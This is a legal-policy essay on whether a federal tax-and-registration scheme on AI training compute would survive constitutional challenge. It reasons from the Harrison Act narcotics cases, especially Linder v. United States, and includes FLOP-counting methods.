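# Regulating Frontier AI Compute Through a Tax and Registration Scheme: Linder v. United States and the Limits of the Federal Taxing Power

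## Federal taxing power, state police power and AI training compute

One of Congress's broadest powers is the taxing power, the authority under Article I, section 8, clause 1 of the US Constitution to lay and collect taxes. Congress has long used it for more than raising revenue. A federal tax usually comes with rules about who must register, what records they must keep and when officials may inspect them, and in some trades those rules have mattered far more than the money. The Harrison Act of 1914 controlled narcotics through a tax of one dollar a year and the rules attached to it. In *Linder v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court limited how far those rules reached into a doctor's practice.

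Congress could try to use the same design, a tax with registration attached, to control who trains the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several senators have already proposed taxes on AI companies. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a tax bill can pass Congress by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other bills often need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster. They add that tax officials already know how to assess, collect and audit, so a levy could start sooner than a new oversight program. But a law that Congress defends as a tax must legally qualify as one.

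### The taxing power and its limits

The states have the police power, a general authority to regulate for health, safety and morals, so a state legislature may ban a product simply because it thinks the product dangerous. Congress can act only under a power the Constitution grants it. The commerce power, its authority over interstate and foreign commerce, now supports a great deal of business regulation, but nineteenth-century judges left trade inside a single state to that state. Congress could then tax a Massachusetts liquor shop but had no power to regulate it.

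The relevant taxes are mostly excise taxes, which fall on an activity, a transaction, or the making or sale of a good. A special tax, or occupational tax, is a fixed annual charge on carrying on a listed occupation. The Constitution puts few conditions on either. In 1867 the U.S. Supreme Court listed three limits on the taxing power: Congress cannot tax exports, must apportion direct taxes among the states, and must make indirect taxes, including excises, uniform throughout the country.

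Apportionment would be nearly unworkable for a compute levy (a tax measured by AI computing). Congress would have to fix the total it wanted to raise and divide it among the states by population, so a populous state with few data centers would owe a large sum from a tiny base. Anyone drafting the levy would therefore want it to count as an excise. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The Federal Taxing Power* that the Supreme Court has not fully explained what separates direct taxes from excises. In 1869 the Court thought direct taxes were head taxes, land taxes, and perhaps taxes on personal property by general valuation. A charge for training a model falls on an activity and looks like an ordinary excise. An annual charge for owning AI chips is more open to challenge because chips are personal property.

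Under an 1884 test set out in the Heritage Foundation's *Uniformity Clause*, a uniform tax must operate "with the same force and effect" wherever its subject is found, but it need not raise the same amount everywhere. In *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an oil tax that exempted wells in the far north of Alaska, and held that Congress may distinguish between similar classes when it defines what it taxes. A tax on every training run above a certain size would be uniform even if nearly all such runs took place in three or four states.

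Registration and record-keeping also need a constitutional basis, usually the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws suited to carrying out its listed powers. Chief Justice John Marshall gave the standard account of the clause in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). He wrote that courts should not measure how necessary a law is if it is really calculated to achieve one of the federal government's aims, but must refuse to enforce it if Congress is using a listed power as a pretext for an aim outside those powers. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted that passage in a 1953 gambling-tax case and conceded that applying it had produced varying results.

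### The charge and the rules attached to it

A tax and registration statute raises two separate questions. The first is whether the charge is a valid tax or a penalty, which punishes unlawful conduct and so cannot rest on the taxing power alone. The second is whether the attached rules (registration, records, order forms, approvals, prohibitions) help to collect the tax. In the first Harrison Act case to test these questions, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the one-dollar tax as plainly valid and focused on whether the rules had a "reasonable relation" to it.

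A court could uphold the tax in an AI statute but strike down a rule attached to it. Suppose Congress taxed developers on the amount of computing they used, and also required them to register, log every large training run and get a federal official's approval before starting one. The charge might be a valid tax, and the log would help an auditor check the amount owed. The approval requirement is harder to defend as tax collection, because a collector can bill for a training run without having approved it.

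### What the courts had settled before 1914

Before the Harrison Act, the U.S. Supreme Court had answered much of the first question in Congress's favor. It had said less about the second, mostly in the *License Tax Cases* of January 1867.

An 1864 act made it an offense to sell lottery tickets or retail liquor without a federal license. Prosecutors charged sellers in New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts, where state law already prohibited the business. The sellers argued that a license grants permission and Congress cannot permit a trade inside a state, so the license was void and nobody could be punished for lacking one. Chief Justice Salmon Chase agreed that Congress could not authorize a business within a state in order to tax it, but wrote that these licenses authorized nothing. They were "mere receipts for taxes", and the ban on unlicensed dealing was only a way of making people pay.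 Congress had used the same form since 1794, when it licensed retailers of wine. In 1866 it removed the ambiguity by replacing the word "license" with "special tax".

For AI, this supports compulsory registration enforced by fines, even where a state has outlawed the activity. It also suggests a limit on registration that rests on the taxing power alone. Such registration only records that the tax was paid, so it is hard to see on what ground an official could refuse to register a developer who had paid.

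Unlike the sellers of 1867, the bank in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Veazie Bank v. Fenno*, decided in December 1869, complained that the tax would ruin it. State-chartered banks had issued most American paper money before the Civil War. During the war Congress created a national currency, and from 1863 it taxed state bank notes, mostly at 1% a year. It then raised the rate to 10% of the notes that a bank paid out after August 1, 1866. The Veazie Bank of Maine paid under protest and sued, arguing that so heavy a tax could only be meant to destroy its right to issue notes.

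Chase answered that courts cannot limit how Congress uses a power it admittedly has, so the remedy for an oppressive tax lies with the voters. He added that Congress, which has the power to provide a national currency, may protect that currency by restraining competing currencies. Justices Nelson and Davis dissented, arguing that the tax fell on the states' power to charter banks and could destroy that power. They reasoned that it could not be a tax on property because a bank's notes are its debts.

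Chase's second answer weakens the case as a precedent for taxes in general, because Congress could have restrained the notes without taxing them. It also weakens the case as a precedent for a compute register. An 1864 act had imposed a similar duty, requiring each state bank to report every month the amount of its notes in circulation. Chase said it could "hardly be doubted" that the reports were meant to inform officials with a view to regulation. That purpose was harmless because Congress had power over the currency, but a reporting rule based only on the taxing power would need a better justification.

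In *McCray v. United States* (1904) the Court relied on the taxing power alone. Congress had taxed margarine at two cents a pound since 1886. In 1902 it raised the rate to ten cents for margarine artificially colored to look like butter and cut it to a quarter of a cent for uncolored margarine. McCray, a licensed retailer, had bought a fifty-pound package of yellow margarine with tax stamps at the lower rate, for 12.5 cents instead of the required five dollars. He argued that hardly anyone would buy white margarine, so the higher rate would wipe out the industry for the benefit of butter makers.

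The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that even this would make no difference. Justice Edward White wrote that when Congress has the power to impose a tax, judges may not ask why it did so or whether the rate is ruinous. If they did, he reasoned, the courts would be abusing their own power to correct an abuse by Congress. White admitted that the currency ground weakened *Veazie Bank* as a precedent, but he found its reasoning on taxes persuasive, and later decisions had affirmed it. Three justices dissented.

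White conceded, for argument's sake, that courts could strike down a tax if Congress had plainly imposed it with no thought of revenue and solely to destroy rights that a free government must respect. The tax on colored margarine fell far short of that test, because states could ban the product outright as a fraud on buyers. Someone challenging a prohibitive compute tax would have to show that training a model is a different kind of activity from passing off margarine as butter.

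By 1914, neither a regulatory motive nor a prohibitive rate was enough to invalidate a federal tax. Courts had tested the rules attached to such taxes much less. The margarine acts also controlled how makers packed and marketed their product, but McCray's case was about the rate he owed.

### Counting training compute

A tax on AI training has to be based on something measurable, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

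For a language model there is a simple estimate. The model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text that developers have split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI models, explains the factor of six. For each token, the forward pass through the network takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. A model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This exceeds both thresholds in *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute rules: the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic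 risk, and the 10²⁶ FLOP at which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report.

A rough formula is adequate for research, but in a tax statute refinements to it change the amount owed. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. If a tenth of the 10¹² parameters were active, the figure would drop to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the tax would fall too. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from how well they score, raises the count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the answers, another to evaluate them with a reference model, and then the standard six operations for learning. The total is about ten operations per parameter for each generated token, so a statute that used the factor of six would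 undertax reinforcement learning of this kind.

An auditor could also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed, and their utilization rate, which is the share of peak speed they actually achieve. Epoch AI puts utilization at around 30 to 50% for large training runs. At 40% utilization, the example model would occupy about 35,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 100 days. But the same number of chips and days would give 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilization and 1.5 × 10²⁶ at 50%. With a tax threshold at 10²⁶, the developer might owe a large tax or none, depending on the utilization rate.

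Developers have logs that would narrow estimates of training compute, and a tax law could require them to keep those logs. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines are a loose precedent. They describe both hardware-based and architecture-based methods, and the trade outlet PPC Land reported that estimates must be accurate to within 30%.

### Why chips look easier to tax than software

Faivre and Cen say that a tax base must be observable, meaning that officials can verify it from records, data or reports. AI software is difficult to observe because it is hard to define, most products pass through several companies, and intangible activity moves easily to another jurisdiction. Compute is easier to observe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as detectable, excludable (someone can deny access to it) and quantifiable, in ways that a model's abilities and training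 data are not. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) likewise list compute among the most visible parts of an AI economy.

Advanced training takes many chips, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide and easy to count, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The chips are also highly specialized and come through a concentrated supply chain, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) stresses, so officials could check a developer's return against suppliers' sales records. Data centers buy electricity and water from utilities that already meter both. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, so there would be few taxpayers, at least at first.

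A chip count is still an imprecise measure of AI training, because a data center may do other work too, and the chips that train a model can also run it for customers, which is called inference. Neither threshold above covers inference, so developers have a way around a training tax. *Beyond Training* describes how an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that does more computing each time it answers. At a flat rate per FLOP of training, the developer of the second design would pay a hundredth of the tax.

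## The Harrison Act upheld: Doremus and Webb, 1919

The bank-note and margarine cases were about how high a tax Congress could impose. The Harrison Act, which became law on December 17, 1914, imposed only a tiny tax. Nearly all of the Act consisted of rules attached to that tax, and breaking any of them could mean five years in prison. The lawsuits over it were therefore about whether such rules help to collect a tax, a question earlier cases had mostly not addressed.

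### Why Congress chose a tax

The Senate Finance Committee's *Registration of Persons Dealing in Opium* (1914), which reprints the House committee's report on the bill, records Congress's reasons. The House committee wrote that the country imported more than 400,000 pounds of opium a year, when 60,000 to 75,000 pounds would have met its medical needs. Most states already required a doctor's prescription for narcotics, but state officials complained that these laws would stay largely ineffective until the federal government controlled imports and interstate trade. The United States had also signed an opium convention at The Hague in January 1912, and the committee thought this obliged Congress to legislate.

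A federal opium commission had spent five years consulting importers, manufacturers, doctors and state officials. Together with representatives of the State, Treasury and Justice departments, it decided that only customs law and the taxing power could control narcotics, and the House committee agreed. The committee gave no estimate of the tax's revenue and said openly that it wanted to confine narcotics to medical channels and help the states enforce their police laws. After *McCray*, that motive could not invalidate the tax itself, but defendants could quote the committee's statement when they challenged the rules.

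### How the Act worked

The Act's full text is in the U.S. Congress' *Public Acts of the Sixty-Third Congress of the United States* (1914). From March 1, 1915, everyone who produced, imported, manufactured, sold, dispensed or gave away opium, coca leaves or drugs derived from them had to register with the local collector of internal revenue and pay a special tax of $1 a year. The requirement covered morphine, heroin and cocaine, and applied to doctors as well as druggists. Employees of a registered person and officials buying for public hospitals or the armed forces did not have to register. Patients did not have to register either, because Congress was taxing the drugs' supply, not their use.

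The Act controlled drug sales mainly through an order form. A druggist who wanted morphine first bought blank forms from the collector, who could sell them only to people who had registered and paid the tax. The collector wrote or stamped the buyer's name on each form. The druggist filled in an order, kept a duplicate and sent the original to a wholesaler. Both had to keep their copies for two years, ready for inspection. Selling without a form was a crime even if buyer and seller had both paid the tax. Someone who had not registered could not get a form, and so could not lawfully buy the drugs unless an exemption applied.

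The most important exemption was for doctors, dentists and veterinary surgeons. They could supply drugs to a patient without an order form "in the course of his professional practice only", as long as they recorded the amount, the date and the patient's name and address, except for patients they attended in person. A druggist could also fill a registered doctor's signed and dated prescription, and had to keep it for two years. The Act did not define professional practice or mention addicts. It also exempted weak preparations, such as remedies with no more than two grains of opium to the ounce.

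Section 8 prohibited "any person" who had not registered and paid from possessing the drugs. Possession was presumptive evidence of guilt, and the defendant had to prove any exemption, such as a prescription written in good faith. Under section 9, any violation of the Act, even a missing duplicate, carried a fine of up to $2,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The Act also let state and local officials who enforced drug laws inspect the order forms and prescriptions. This seems to have done little for federal tax collection, but it fits what the House committee had written about helping the states.

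The Treasury Department's *Internal Revenue Regulations No. 35* (1916) show how the system ran from day to day. A druggist with two shops had to register each one. Order forms came in tablets of ten, with a carbon sheet, for ten cents. Every applicant filed a sworn inventory of the drugs on hand, and a collector who thought someone was buying too many forms could demand a sworn statement of everything received in the past three months. Revenue officers had to visit registered premises and check the records.

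Collectors also refused to register anyone who would not swear that the law allowed them to carry on the business or profession they named. For a doctor, that meant a state license. So federal officials turned away people who were willing to pay, but they relied on a state's decision about who could practice. Officials running a compute register could do the same only where a state licensed AI developers. In the same regulations, three years before the Supreme Court considered the matter, the tax office advised druggists to refuse any prescription for more than a patient's "immediate needs" in legitimate practice.

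### What the tax could raise

Congress set aside $150,000 to enforce the Act, as much as 150,000 one-dollar tax payments would raise. In February 1919 it raised the rates and added a stamp tax of one cent an ounce on drugs that importers or producers put on the market. Dealers could then sell a drug only in or from its original stamped package, and a missing stamp was evidence of a violation by whoever held the drug. The U.S. Supreme Court later listed the new rates, and the Commissioner of Internal Revenue (1926) published the number of registrations in each class. These figures give a rough idea of what the special tax could yield in a year.

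| Class | Annual tax from 1919 | Registrations, June 1926 | Yield if all paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importers and manufacturers | $24 | 322 | $7,728 |
| Wholesale dealers | $12 | 1,826 | $21,912 |
| Retail dealers | $6 | 48,459 | $290,754 |
| Doctors and other practitioners | $3 | 143,879 | $431,637 |
| Total | | 194,486 | $752,031 |

Importers brought in about 5.9 million ounces of taxable drugs that year, which would have yielded another $59,000 or so in tax at a cent an ounce. These figures are calculated from the 1919 rates, not taken from receipts, but they suggest that the tax raised roughly $800,000 a year. At the original rate of $1, the same registrations would have raised about $194,000, not much more than the enforcement budget.

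The stamp tax also improved the government's legal position. Before 1919, a dealer owed the same dollar whether he sold one ounce or a thousand pounds, so an order form could show who ought to register but could not affect how much anyone owed. Once each ounce was taxed, tracing sales became part of collecting the tax. In *Nigro v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court called the amended Act "a genuine taxing act" and applied the order-form rule to all sellers, including those with no duty to register. A per-FLOP tax would have a similar advantage over a flat registration fee, because the developer's logs would determine how much tax it owed.

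### The possession rule, 1916

The first of these cases to reach the Supreme Court concerned possession. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged a doctor, Jin Fuey Moy, with conspiring to put one dram of morphine (about four grams) into the possession of Willie Martin, who had not registered. The doctor had written Martin a prescription, but according to the indictment it was meant to supply an addict and not as medicine. The charge was valid only if section 8 applied to Martin.

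In *United States v. Jin Fuey Moy* (1916), the government openly argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that Congress had made the Act look like a tax to give it "a coating of constitutionality". It said the Act was really a police measure carrying out the opium convention, and that "any person" should therefore be read literally.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected this reading under constitutional avoidance, the rule that a court reads a statute, where it fairly can, so as not to raise serious doubts about its validity. Congress had assumed that some opium would come from within the states, and making it a crime to possess such opium would raise "the gravest question of power". The treaty did not remove the doubt, since Congress had presented the Act as a registration and taxing law and the convention had not required a ban on possession. Holmes also objected that a very large share of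 the population probably had some preparation of opium, and the government's reading would make them all presumptively guilty of an offense carrying five years in prison.

Holmes concluded that "any person not registered" meant someone whom section 1 required to register. The indictment did not put Martin in that class, so his possession of the drug was not a crime under the Act. Holmes was willing to assume that Congress had a moral purpose as well as a financial one, but he said Congress could pursue it only "within the limits of a revenue measure". Justices Hughes and Pitney dissented.

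The ruling protected ordinary users from the possession rule but did not help their suppliers. Doctors and druggists were the easiest suppliers to find because they had all registered.

### *United States v. Doremus*

Doremus was a Texas doctor who had registered and paid his tax. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Doremus* (1919), he was indicted for supplying a man named Ameris with 500 one-sixth-grain heroin tablets. One count charged that he did so without an order form. Another charged that he knew Ameris was an addict, was not treating him for any disease, and supplied the tablets to gratify his appetite for the drug. The government needed both allegations because a doctor treating a patient in the course of practice did not need a form.

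The federal district court ruled for Doremus. It held section 2, which contained the order-form rule and its exemptions, unconstitutional because it was not a revenue measure and invaded the states' police power. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, where nobody appeared for Doremus, so the justices had only the government's brief.

That brief had little in common with the government's argument of 1916. The lawyers now conceded that the Act had a moral purpose but maintained that its main purpose was to stop dealers from escaping the tax. Dealers paid the tax and consumers did not, and the lawyers argued that because narcotics pass easily from hand to hand, a would-be dealer could pose as a patient, collect stock from a doctor or druggist and never register. Congress had closed that gap by allowing doctors to supply only genuine patients and druggists to fill only genuine prescriptions.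 The lawyers added that once a court finds a tax valid, it should accept the rules for collecting it in all but the most extraordinary cases.

Justice William Day, writing for a majority of five, accepted most of this. He thought nobody could successfully dispute the tax itself, and he repeated the settled rule that Congress's motives do not matter. Congress may not use authority that belongs wholly to the states, but a law is valid if it has "some reasonable relation" to the taxing power, even if a state could regulate the same business.

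Day reasoned that section 2's order forms and exemptions "tend to keep the traffic aboveboard and subject to inspection" by tax officials. He said they also made it harder for unauthorized people to get the drugs and sell them secretly without paying the tax. He gave the example of Ameris, an addict who might have sold some of his 500 tablets untaxed instead of taking them all himself. Congress could reasonably want to prevent such sales.

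The argument about visibility is good. If every lawful sale between dealers leaves two documents, a collector can trace the drug from importer to shop and notice anyone trading without registering. The argument about Ameris is weaker. If he had resold the tablets, he would have evaded a special tax of one dollar, and the indictment alleged that Doremus supplied them to satisfy Ameris's own craving. Day thought it enough that Congress might have thought resale likely, so he did not need evidence of it. He concluded only that he could not agree that the rules "can have nothing to do with" collecting revenue. Under that standard, a rule survives if a judge can imagine some tax evasion it would prevent.

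Chief Justice White dissented in a single sentence, joined by Justices McKenna, Van Devanter and McReynolds. He agreed with the district court that these parts of the Act were "a mere attempt by Congress to exert a power not delegated", namely the police power of the states.

White's vote in *Doremus* is compatible with his opinion in *McCray*, which concerned the size of a tax rather than rules of conduct. A judge can believe that Congress may set any tax rate and still deny that it may tell a doctor whom to supply. White did not explain his vote, so this distinction is only the most likely explanation. With one more vote on his side, the Court would have struck down the order-form rule four years after it took effect.

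### *Webb v. United States*

On the same day, March 3, 1919, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a case about a Memphis doctor named Webb and a druggist named Goldbaum. Webb prescribed morphine to habitual users for fifty cents a prescription. He did not examine each case or try to reduce the dose, but prescribed as much as people wanted to continue their usual use. In eleven months he wrote more than 4,000 of these prescriptions, which Goldbaum filled. Goldbaum bought thirty times as much morphine as the average druggist with a larger general business. One user, Rabens, came from another state and left with ten prescriptions for a dram each, all in false names.

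A jury convicted both men of conspiracy. The appeals court then certified three questions, meaning that it asked the Supreme Court to settle points of law before it decided the appeal:

1. Does the Act prohibit a druggist from selling morphine to someone who has no prescription and is not eligible for an order form?
2. If so, is that prohibition unconstitutional?
3. If a doctor orders morphine for a habitual user, to keep him comfortable and not in an attempt to cure him, is the order a prescription?

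Relying on *Doremus*, Day answered yes to the first question and no to the second. He also answered no to the third, writing that calling such an order a prescription would be "so plain a perversion of meaning" that no discussion was needed. The same four justices dissented as in *Doremus*.

The third answer needed more discussion than it got. Webb and Goldbaum had both registered and paid the tax. Goldbaum had bought his stock on official order forms and kept every record the Act required, so a collector could have traced the morphine from the wholesaler to the prescription file. Rabens may well have been a dealer posing as a patient, and a ruling about him would have fitted the revenue argument. But the certified question concerned the doctor's purpose, not resale, false names or quantity, and the Court's answer made an attempt at a cure the test of a real prescription.

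Congress needed an exemption that let patients get drugs without registering but that dealers could not use. It limited the exemption with the words "professional practice", so revenue officers, prosecutors and judges had to decide what counted as proper medicine in order to apply a tax law. A compute tax that exempted "legitimate research" would similarly require them to decide which research is legitimate.

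### Good faith and large quantities, 1920 and 1922

Jin Fuey Moy returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1920, this time after a conviction on eight counts. He had prescribed morphine in Pittsburgh to strangers who said they used it, after examining them superficially or not at all. He prescribed 8 to 16 drams at a time and charged a dollar a dram. One drugstore filled all the prescriptions, hundreds a month.

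His lawyers objected that a doctor who writes a prescription does not sell anything. Justice Mahlon Pitney replied that anyone who helps to bring about an unlawful sale is guilty of it. He added that the exemption for doctors applied "strictly within the appropriate bounds" of professional practice and did not cover supplying drugs to satisfy an addict's craving. The evidence showed a business, and a jury could easily have found that some buyers meant to resell. But Pitney's wording also covered a doctor with one addicted patient and no financial interest in the drugstore.

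Prosecutors tested the limits of that wording in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Behrman* (1922). Behrman, a registered doctor, had given an addict named Willie King three prescriptions, for 150 grains of heroin, 360 grains of morphine and 210 grains of cocaine. King was to take the drugs himself in divided doses over several days. The indictment did not allege bad faith. The government admitted that addiction is a disease and that Behrman honestly believed his method would cure it, but argued that no such method could work.

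Day, again writing for the majority, held that the indictment described a crime. Prosecutors did not have to allege intent because the Act did not make it part of the offense. Using a standard reference work, Day calculated that King had received more than 3,000 ordinary doses, with only his weakened will to control what he did with them. King would either feed his addiction or pass the drugs on unlawfully, and only the second has an obvious connection with the tax.

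The same reference work gives the ordinary dose of morphine as a fifth of a grain. At that dose, Rabens's ten drams came to 3,000 doses and Jin Fuey Moy's prescriptions to between 2,400 and 4,800. Habitual users take far more than an ordinary dose, but someone could still sell these quantities. The Court could have based all three decisions on the risk of resale, but it chose broader language about cravings and cures.

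Holmes dissented in *Behrman*, joined by Justices Brandeis and McReynolds. Since the prosecutors had not alleged bad faith, he thought the Court had to assume that Behrman wrote the prescriptions honestly and in the regular course of practice. The words of the Act allowed such prescriptions, in his view, even if they were foolish. He thought it wrong to create a crime by interpretation "without a word of warning" to doctors. He added that the government could have charged Behrman with bad faith and let a jury decide, but had preferred a strained reading of the statute.

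Day had conceded that prescribing a single dose, or even a number of doses, might not be a crime. Three years later, the Court relied on that concession in *Linder* to narrow all of these rulings.

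## Linder v. United States, 1925

Charles O. Linder was a licensed doctor in Spokane, Washington, registered under the Harrison Act. On or about April 1, 1922, he gave one tablet of morphine and three tablets of cocaine to Ida Casey, whom he knew to be addicted to both drugs. A federal grand jury indicted him in June. The trial jury acquitted him on every count except the one about these four tablets, and the court of appeals upheld that conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in *Linder v. United States* on April 13, 1925.

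### The indictment and the jury instruction

Prosecutors charged Linder with supplying the drugs without an official order form, and listed facts that they thought put him outside the exemption for doctors treating patients. In the charge, which the U.S. Supreme Court reprinted in full, they alleged that Casey had no disease that called for the drugs except addiction, and that Linder was not treating her for anything else. They also alleged that neither he nor a nurse administered the tablets. They said he let her take them away to use in divided doses, with nothing to stop her from passing them on, and that taking them all at once would more than satisfy her craving.

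The prosecutors had good reason to think this was enough, because the Court had accepted a very similar indictment in *Behrman*. The government argued that *Behrman* made the charge against Linder clearly sufficient. The obvious difference was that Linder's case involved four tablets, while Behrman's involved more than 3,000 ordinary doses.

The trial judge told the jurors to convict if Linder knew that Casey was addicted and supplied the drugs to satisfy her craving. The judge told them to acquit if Linder believed in good faith that she had cancer or a stomach ulcer and wanted to relieve her pain, or if they had a reasonable doubt about that. Good faith was therefore a defense for a doctor who believed he was treating another disease, but not for one who thought addiction itself needed treatment.

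### McReynolds's argument

Justice James McReynolds wrote the opinion. He had dissented in *Doremus* and *Webb* and had joined Holmes's dissent in *Behrman*. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out that Holmes and Brandeis joined McReynolds in *Linder*, although both had voted in 1919 to uphold the order-form rule. Their votes were consistent because McReynolds narrowed the rule without questioning its validity.

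McReynolds began by noting that the prosecutors had not disputed Linder's good faith or denied that Casey was a patient. Nor had they claimed that Linder's treatment fell below medical standards or that he had acted outside the course of his practice. McReynolds counted each omission in Linder's favor. This was generous, because section 8 of the Act did not require prosecutors to rule out "the aforesaid exemptions" in an indictment. McReynolds reprinted that provision but did not discuss whether it covered the doctors' exemption in section 2.

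He then turned to the Constitution, combining Holmes's 1916 point that the Act could operate only as a revenue measure with the pretext rule from *McCulloch*. In his version, a provision is invalid if it is "not naturally and reasonably adapted" to the federal power behind it and serves solely to achieve something that plainly belongs to the states. His authorities included *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), which struck down a ban on the interstate shipment of goods made with child labor, and the *Child Labor Tax Case* (1922), which struck down a tax on employers who used it.

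This wording requires a closer fit between rule and tax than Day's test in *Doremus* did. A rule "naturally and reasonably adapted" to collection must actually help collect the tax. But McReynolds kept the words "solely" and "plainly", so a rule that substantially helped collection would probably survive even if Congress cared more about its other effects.

McReynolds invoked constitutional avoidance and used this test to interpret the Act, not to strike any of it down. He thought it obvious that "direct control of medical practice in the states" was beyond federal power. Congress could affect medical practice incidentally through a taxing act, but only as far as was reasonably appropriate for enforcing the tax.

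Justice McReynolds observed that the Act did not mention addicts or prescribe any method of treating them. He called them "diseased, and proper subjects for such treatment". He refused to infer that a doctor had acted improperly solely because the doctor had given an addict four small tablets, in good faith and in the ordinary course of practice, to relieve the effects of addiction. Whether a doctor was really practicing medicine depended on the evidence in each case, and pretending to practice did not make an ordinary drug sale lawful.

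Finally, McReynolds reasoned that someone in Casey's condition was unlikely to sell the few tablets she had, so the prosecutors had alleged nothing "sufficient materially to imperil orderly collection of revenue". In *Doremus*, the possibility of resale had been enough. McReynolds asked whether resale was reasonably probable, a much harder test for the government to meet, since almost any taxed product might be resold. Even if Casey had sold the tablets, the Treasury would probably have lost no more than the six-dollar special tax on a retail dealer.

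### What remained of *Webb* and *Behrman*

McReynolds overruled none of the earlier cases. He went through them one by one and tied each to its facts.

He agreed with Holmes's 1916 ruling on possession that section 8 had to be limited to people with a duty to register to avoid grave constitutional doubts, and he added that possession created no presumption of guilt against anyone else. Casey, who was not a dealer, was therefore not presumed guilty of a crime for holding the tablets.

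His treatment of *Doremus* is less convincing. He wrote that the Court's sharp division in that case showed judges must construe the Act strictly. But a five-to-four decision is as binding as a unanimous one, and the majority had not construed section 2 strictly.

*Webb* was a more serious obstacle, because the Court had said there that an order meant to keep a habitual user comfortable was not a prescription. McReynolds replied that the appeals court's question in *Webb* had not specified a quantity of drugs or a period of use. The facts behind it showed a doctor and a druggist conspiring to sell morphine in bulk. In his view, the Court's answer did not forbid every good-faith prescription meant "temporarily to alleviate an addict's pains" and written without intent to defeat the revenue.

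The word "temporarily" left long-term prescribing unresolved. *Webb* had concerned maintaining a user's customary dose, which could go on for years, and McReynolds did not say that a doctor could do that. An honest doctor who kept a patient on a steady supply of morphine still could not be sure of staying within the law.

McReynolds wrote that Pitney's words about cravings in the 1920 case against Jin Fuey Moy applied only to similar circumstances. Jin Fuey Moy was a doctor who charged by the dram and had become a party to drug sales.

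McReynolds had to reinterpret *Behrman* more than any other decision. Day had treated the doctor's intent as irrelevant, but McReynolds presented the case as one about evidence. An enormous quantity of drugs given to an addict "without explanation" had seemed enough to exclude genuine medical practice. On this reading, a large quantity matters because it suggests bad faith, which is close to what Holmes had argued in dissent.

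McReynolds concluded that *Behrman* could not mean that an honest doctor following fair medical standards may never give an addict moderate amounts of drugs to take alone. He wrote that enforcing the tax required no "such drastic rule" and that an Act of that scope would certainly run into grave constitutional difficulties. He also relied on Day's concession that smaller amounts might be lawful.

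### Holding and dictum

The Court held that the facts in the indictment did not amount to a crime under section 2. A registered doctor who acted in good faith and by fair medical standards could give an addict a moderate amount of a drug to take unsupervised, in order to relieve the effects of addiction. The justices reversed Linder's conviction and sent the case back to the district court. They left the tax, the register and the order forms in force, and prosecutors could still charge a doctor whose practice was a cover for selling drugs.

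The sentence about direct control of medical practice is the best-known part of the opinion, but it is dictum, meaning that it was not necessary to the decision and does not bind later courts. Congress had not tried to control medical practice directly, so no such law was before the Court. McReynolds's warning about constitutional difficulties mattered more to the result because it was his reason for reading the Act narrowly, but he was expressing doubt about a statute that Congress had not passed. If Congress had amended the Act to ban maintenance doses explicitly, judges could not have avoided the constitutional question by interpretation.

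The distinction would matter for a compute tax. Suppose Congress required registered developers to train models "in the ordinary course of a lawful business", and officials claimed this let them reject unsafe training plans. A court following *Linder* could reject that interpretation and leave the register intact. If Congress wrote the safety approval into the statute itself, a developer could cite *Linder* as a reason to doubt that the requirement is constitutional, but not as a holding that it is unconstitutional.

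### Challenges to the Act itself, 1926 to 1928

McReynolds soon invited the constitutional challenge that the Court had avoided in *Linder*. The justices heard *United States v. Daugherty* in December 1925 and decided it on January 4, 1926, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. Daugherty*. McReynolds, again writing for a unanimous Court, upheld a fifteen-year sentence under the Harrison Act that he thought extremely harsh. Nobody had disputed the Act's constitutionality in the lower courts, but he recalled how sharply *Doremus* had divided the justices and wrote that the doctrine of *Linder* and the child labor cases "may necessitate a review of that question" if someone raised it properly.

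In his 2012 essay *Nigro v. United States: The Most Disingenuous Supreme Court Opinion, Ever*, the law professor A. Christopher Bryant calls this an extraordinary step. McReynolds had told defense lawyers that the Court was willing to reconsider a seven-year-old precedent and had outlined the argument for them.

A man named Alston, who had pleaded guilty in Iowa to buying morphine and cocaine from unstamped packages, argued that the whole amended Act was an attempt to regulate matters that belonged to the states. In 1927 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to consider the Act as a whole. Justice McReynolds looked only at the provisions Alston had broken, the 1919 stamp tax and the accompanying stamped-package rule, and found them clearly within the taxing power. They had raised substantial revenue and did not absolutely prohibit buying or selling, and he saw no sign that Congress was using a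 pretended tax to invade the powers of the states.

McReynolds added that these provisions had "no necessary connection" with any part of the Act whose validity someone might reasonably dispute. Bryant reads this as saving the stronger challenge, to the order forms, for a later case. The remark also shows that a taxpayer who breaks a rule that plainly helps collect the tax cannot avoid liability by pointing to a more doubtful rule elsewhere in the same law.

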